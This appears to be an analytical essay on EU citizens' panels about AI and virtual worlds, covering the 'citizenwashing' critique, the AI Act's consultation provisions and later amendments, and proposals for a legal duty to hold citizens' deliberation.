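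The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union told the press in *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024) that there was "still some distance" between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment. It also wrongly claimed that the Act does not mention AI's environmental impact. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption and encourages voluntary codes on sustainability. The press release therefore overstated the gap, but these provisions still fall far short of the panel's proposal that authorities should weigh each use of AI against its environmental impact.

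### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart argue that both panels were "citizenwashing", in which an authority appears to act for a representative group of people while making sure that their views cannot seriously change its plans. They also claim that the panels gave democratic cover to policies that serve "big tech", which they define as companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon.

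The two researchers had unusually good access to what happened. At every session they took notes in the plenaries and in as many working groups as they could, and they compared impressions with other observers. They interviewed organisers and talked to facilitators and members. One sorted the recommendations by theme and the other checked the coding. They also built a database of the experts' employers and roles. In the Belgian panel they could follow only the French-speaking working groups, though they heard similar arguments from Dutch speakers in the plenaries.

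Much of their evidence concerns how the organisers framed the subject. The first benefit listed in the information kit for the virtual worlds panel was trying on clothes while shopping online. The Belgian organisers gave members a reading list that included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division, alongside science fiction such as *Blade Runner 2049*. They also stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China, which makes faster development seem urgent before anyone has discussed whether it is desirable.

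After a talk on AI in defence, a member of the Belgian panel remarked that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator cut the member off and turned to someone else, although the expert later addressed the point briefly. This was more serious than a bland information kit because it limited what a member could say, though a single interruption does not establish a pattern.

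The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, most of them from research, consulting and business. Petit and Oleart found no critics among them from trade unions or digital rights groups. Such groups were arguing at the time that the AI Act did too little for human rights, so panel members did not hear an obvious side of the debate.

The evidence from the virtual worlds panel's list of speakers is more mixed. The final report names eight Commission officials as experts, as many as there were invited outside speakers, which supports the finding that Commission staff were prominent. The outside speakers came from Renault and two consultancies, but also from an organisation of investigative journalists and the European Citizen Action Service, a group that promotes citizens' rights. None worked for the big tech companies that Petit and Oleart name.

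The link to big tech is the weakest part of the argument. Petit and Oleart rely on other research to show that these companies lobbied heavily on EU digital law, and do not trace that lobbying to either panel. In the Communication, the European Commission warned that large platforms could set the standards for virtual worlds and shut out smaller firms, and promised to support open standards to prevent this. European industry seems more likely than big tech to benefit from the strategy, judging by who leads the new partnership.

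Petit and Oleart also make the panels' conclusions sound friendlier to business than they were. They overlook most of the seven demands for law on virtual worlds, and they cite the recommendation on coloured doors as evidence that members feared regulation would harm companies' competitiveness. But members had written that banning all use of data would harm competitiveness, and they still wanted the doors to be mandatory.

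The account of the Belgian panel has the same problem. According to Petit and Oleart, calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships dominated the panel's economic ideas, while environmental and social effects received little attention. The panel did want more investment and worried about scaring business away, so this reading has some basis, but it leaves out about half of what members said. They also called monopolies unsustainable, proposed taxing the profits from AI, and devoted one of their nine messages to the environment.

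The Belgian panel was also not very good publicity for EU policy. Belgium chaired the Council when it approved the AI Act, and a day later Belgium's own press office announced that citizens found the Act inadequate. A government that wanted a panel only to make the law look popular would probably not have publicized that finding.

The organisers of the virtual worlds panel had described it differently in 2023. The European Commission presented the information given to members as balanced. The consultancy Missions Publiques reported that 91% of members enjoyed the group work in the online session, and that 66% gave excellent feedback on the plenary and the experts. These figures do little to answer the criticism, because people can enjoy a one-sided briefing. More usefully, Missions Publiques also observed that some members in rural areas struggled to connect to the virtual venue, and that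 access then became an important topic. Petit and Oleart regard the choice of venue as a sign of excessive faith in technology, but members seem to have learned something about the technology's limits by using it.

The consultancy Missions Publiques also had an interest in the outcome. Petit and Oleart report that it had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before officials chose the topic. Organisers nevertheless told panel members that the topic came from citizens' work at the Conference on the Future of Europe.

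Petit and Oleart acknowledge that their interpretation is partly subjective, and that agreement between a panel and existing policy is not a problem in itself. Their method is well suited to showing how organisers steered a discussion, but it cannot show what members would have recommended with other speakers and a different question. That would require a second panel on the same subject. They also undercount the demands for law, and so overlook some of the best evidence for their own case. The virtual worlds panel went beyond what the Commission wanted to hear by asking for binding rules on energy, repairs and work, and the Commission credited it mainly for the ideas that required no new law.

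## Should citizens' deliberation be required by AI law?

The Commission and the Belgian government held their panels by choice, as no EU law required them to consult citizens chosen by lot about technology or to respond to what those citizens said. In the European Commission's *Closing Session of the European Citizens’ Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society*, officials call the panels "a regular feature of democratic life in the EU", but the Commission still decides when to hold one and on what subject. Some campaigners want a legal duty instead.

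### What the law requires now

The AI Act's main channel for outside advice is its advisory forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Commission appoints the forum's members from among "stakeholders with recognised expertise in the field of AI", which excludes nearly everyone a lottery would select. The membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum meets at least twice a year, publishes an annual report, and gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them.

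The Commission appointed the AI Act's advisory forum on 1 June 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Only 36 of them represent non-profit organisations, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, which defends civil society and has a staff member on the forum, also complains that selection took nine months after applications closed. The forum therefore missed the work on guidelines for high-risk AI and the negotiations on amending the Act. The number of non-profits is only a rough guide to whose interests members serve, because many trade associations are also non-profits.

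The Act also has rules for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Before using most high-risk systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights. So must companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27*, which gives the text from before the 2026 amendments, requires deployers to identify the groups likely to be affected, the harm they could suffer, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. Deployers must then notify the supervisory authority, but they do not have to speak to anyone from the affected groups.

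Parliament had wanted the law to require more. It added a mandatory assessment to the bill as Article 29a, which the data rights agency AWO (2023) describes in a legal opinion. The table compares Parliament's June 2023 position, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, with the law adopted a year later.

| Subject | Parliament's position, 2023 | The law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Deployers, except smaller firms, must involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and give them six weeks to respond | Deployers "could" involve them, according to a recital |
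| High-risk AI at work | Employers must consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching agreement | Employers must inform workers and their representatives |
| AI literacy | The EU and member states must promote it to allow "democratic control" of AI | Providers and deployers must train their staff; a recital mentions democratic control |

The European Commission's *Recital 96* suggests that deployers involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society "where appropriate", particularly when public authorities use AI. Deployers do not have to follow this suggestion, because a recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own. Employers may still have to consult staff under other EU or national laws.

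The EU then loosened the Act before the duty to carry out assessments had begun to apply. The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk uses that require an assessment now come under the rules only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also reports "greater allowances" on the assessments and softer requirements on AI literacy. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* says the EU made these changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

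The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU has signed it. Article 19 commits each party to seek to ensure, "as appropriate", that important questions about AI are duly considered through public discussion and consultation with a range of stakeholders. Public discussion is a broader idea than anything in the AI Act. A government could help meet this commitment by holding a citizens' panel or by putting a questionnaire online.

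### Organisations and citizens chosen by lot

Trade unions and digital rights groups answer to their members, have staff who know the subject, and can defend a position for years. If an authority ignores their advice, they can campaign. Citizens chosen by lot answer to nobody, and their role ends after the third weekend. But panels bring in people who would never join such a group or respond to a consultation, and many of them arrive without a settled view.

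Parliament's 2023 wording on involving affected people would have helped with decisions about individual AI systems, while citizens' panels are better suited to general rules, such as which uses the law should ban. Suppose a city wants to use software that flags suspected benefit fraud. Benefit claimants and the groups that advise them know what a false accusation does to a household, but a panel of 60 residents might include only a handful of claimants. Whether cities should be allowed to use such software at all also concerns taxpayers, and a panel could reasonably discuss that.

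### Who is asking for a duty

The clearest demand for mandatory deliberation came from the Conference on the Future of Europe. Its panel on democracy recommended a binding law requiring the EU to hold a citizens' assembly every 12 to 18 months. The plenary kept the binding law but dropped the fixed interval. It also wanted the institutions to justify any decision not to take up an assembly's results. The proposal covers EU policy in general and does not single out AI.

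Campaigners have since made more modest proposals. Democracy International (2026) wants a citizens' panel on democratic resilience every two years and a permanent Citizen Advisory Group. Both would belong to the Centre for Democratic Resilience, which coordinates Europe's responses to threats to democracy. The European Citizen Action Service led work on digital guidelines that drew on consultation in ten member states and made "Active Participation" one of two pillars. Their summary on Policy Commons mentions no legal duty to hold panels. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued more broadly for shifting EU digital policy from "tech sovereignty" towards "tech citizenship".

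The Belgian panel's members wanted their work to produce results. The Missions Publiques version of their report (2024) refers to citizens' "desire to play an active role in political decisions". One member hoped for "concrete actions", according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), which praises the panel but does not call for a law requiring more such panels. At the handover in May 2024, the prime minister told members that "it is up to us to continue the work", as quoted in the Permanent Representation of Belgium to the EU's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

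Missions Publiques promotes citizens' panels and sells them. It organised the virtual worlds panel and the Belgian panel with partner organisations, and its *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience* names the Commission as the "customer" for the 2026 panel. Petit and Oleart attribute the spread of citizens' panels partly to lobbying by such consultancies. A legal duty to hold panels would guarantee these consultancies business. This is a good reason to look for evidence from people who do not run panels for a living, though it does not make the consultancies' arguments wrong.

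None of these groups calls for AI law to require citizens' panels. People who ask for participation in AI law usually want a role for organisations, as ECNL does, or for the people a system affects, as Parliament did. The demands for panels chosen by lot concern EU policy in general.

One can still argue from events so far that AI law should require citizens' deliberation. The EU had settled the AI Act before the Belgian panel met, and no citizens' panel preceded the Omnibus. A legal duty would matter most when a panel is inconvenient, because an authority that is free to choose will tend not to hold one then.

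### Three possible designs

In 2022 the Commission promised to hold citizens' panels before certain key proposals, and a law could require one before every major proposal. However, "major" would be hard to define. The Commission presented the Omnibus as targeted simplification and could easily have argued that it fell below the threshold. A narrower duty to hold a panel before each evaluation of the AI Act might work better. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that, so everyone would know in advance when a panel was due.

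Belgium's German-speaking region has had a permanent system of citizens' assemblies in law since 2019. A council of 24 citizens drawn by lot chooses the subjects, and separate assemblies, also drawn by lot, discuss them. Citizens therefore control the agenda, unlike in the virtual worlds panel or the Belgian panel on AI. The regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' proposals and explain any refusal. But the region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, so its politicians can hardly avoid meeting the people whose proposals they reject. An EU version would need interpreters for 24 languages and would be much more remote from citizens. Democracy International's advisory group would also be permanent, but it would advise a single centre.

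The Conference's plenary wanted a **duty to give reasons** as part of its proposal, but this duty could also be adopted without the rest. Institutions would have to reply to every recommendation and explain each refusal. The Commission never had to explain, for instance, why ten of the virtual worlds panel's recommendations led to no obvious action. Officials could still give formulaic reasons, such as a lack of EU powers, but other people could check and challenge those reasons.

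The duty to give reasons is the strongest option because it would require few resources, leave decisions with elected politicians, and apply to any panel an institution chose to hold. It would not make a reluctant institution hold a panel, so a fixed date linked to the AI Act's evaluations would be a useful addition.

### Would everyone else have to defer?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes giving panels power because she thinks it would make other people less free. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people govern themselves only if they can accept the laws they live under for reasons they understand. A panel starts as a cross-section of the public, but its members hear evidence, argue and change their minds, so by the end they may no longer think as the public does. If the authorities do what the panel says, everyone else has to go along with its conclusion without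 having been persuaded, on the grounds that a few strangers have thought about it harder. Lafont calls this blind deference. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many", she writes, in a passage that Petit and Oleart quote with approval.

Members of the Belgian panel, for example, came to trust AI much more after hearing talks that most other Belgians did not hear. If a government relaxed its AI rules because of the panel's increased trust, it would be relying on a change of mind that the public had not shared.

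Organisers reply that their panels only advise. In *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, Wetherall-Grujić (2024) notes that critics accuse panels of taking power from elected representatives, and that such arguments contributed to the British Labour Party's decision to drop a plan for them. He thinks the critics misunderstand what panels usually do. Maarten Demarsin, a Belgian organiser, told him that the aim was "not to replace the role of legislators".

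This is a good answer as long as legislators remain free to reject a panel's recommendations. They would keep that freedom if the law only required them to hold a panel or to give reasons. Lafont herself accepts panels that challenge existing policy or draw attention to a neglected problem, provided the wider public then debates what they say.

Some theorists, including Hélène Landemore, a leading advocate of assemblies chosen by lot, would go further and give these assemblies real power. People who share her view can point out that most voters also defer to members of parliament whose debates they never follow. But parties have to defend their positions in public before the next election, when voters can punish them, and panels face nothing similar.

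Lafont's condition of a wider debate is also hard to meet. The Conference on the Future of Europe's events drew some 650,000 participants. That is a large number for a consultation, but only about one in 700 EU residents, even if nobody attended twice.

### Unions, agendas and time

Petit and Oleart object that panels sideline parties, trade unions and civil society. An official who has heard from 150 "everyday citizens" may feel less need to listen to a union, even though the union will still be representing workers when employers install AI software. Panels also aim for agreement, which can obscure conflicts of interest between, say, workers and employers.

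Panels can involve organisations. Unions and rights groups could help choose the speakers and give evidence. The law could also strengthen their position separately, for instance by restoring Parliament's proposed duty to consult workers' representatives. If the EU instead required citizens' panels and left workers with only a right to be informed, it would largely confirm Petit and Oleart's argument.

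A duty to hold panels would not stop organisers from steering them either. The authority could still choose a narrow question, friendly speakers and a contractor who hoped for more work. Supporters can rightly answer that the authority has even more control today, because it can also decide not to hold a panel. But a badly run panel may be worse than none if it lends a policy unearned support. Any law that required panels would therefore need to give someone else control over the question and the speakers. The German-speaking region's citizens' council shows how to do this for the question.

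Critics also doubt that ordinary people can master a subject as technical as AI. Jonathan Moskovic, who sat on the Belgian panel's oversight committee, told Wetherall-Grujić that democracy should assume "nothing is too complex for citizens to have a say on", given enough time and inclusive methods. Panels have dealt with soil quality in Ireland and mitochondrial donation in Australia. But in the EU's own Conference panels, members weighed arguments less readily on digital policy than on other subjects. Three weekends may be enough to decide whether police should scan faces in a crowd, but probably not to set a technical threshold for regulating AI models.

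Each citizens' panel has a substantial cost, including travel and interpretation. Holding one before every digital law would be hard to justify because many of those laws are narrow. One panel every four years, before each evaluation of the AI Act, would be much easier to justify.

The time a panel takes is a weaker objection to requiring one than it looks. The virtual worlds panel took two months from its first session to its last, plus recruitment time, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to pass. A bigger problem is that AI can change a good deal between a panel's last session and the final vote. This is another reason to ask panels about lasting principles, such as who should be responsible for a machine's decision.

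### The 2026 panel on democratic resilience

The Commission's latest panel is a test of how well its voluntary system works. About 150 citizens met over three weekends between 18 September and 22 November 2026 to discuss how to strengthen European democracy. They gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* lists AI and technological sovereignty among the main topics, along with safe social media and political transparency.

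The announcement does not describe what the panel wanted done about AI. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) sorts the recommendations into four groups: citizen participation, the gap between citizens and institutions, information and technology, and social cohesion. The information and technology group covers reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy, which suggests that members discussed AI mainly as a source of false or misleading content, and less in relation to work, policing or public services. Technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, is part of Virkkunen's job title, so someone other than the members may have put it on the agenda.

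The organisers tried to involve more people through more than 500 local events and an online platform, which fed into the panel's work. This goes some way towards the wider debate that Lafont wants, but most of it happened before the panel reached its conclusions, and she is more concerned with what happens afterwards.

The European Commission has committed to very little. Three days before the panel's last session ended, it said in *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy* that the results would "feed directly into" its work on democracy. After receiving the results, it said they would inform this work, The Brussels Times reported. The Commission did not name a law or a deadline in either announcement, or promise to reply to each recommendation.

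The virtual worlds panel knew that a Communication was coming within months. The 2026 panel, by contrast, followed the European Democracy Shield, a strategy the Commission had already presented in November 2025. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy*, the results will feed into "ongoing and future EU initiatives", a phrase that could cover almost any policy. Without a specific proposal to compare with the recommendations, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the panel made a difference. A written response to all 23 recommendations would help, but the Commission is not obliged to publish one.
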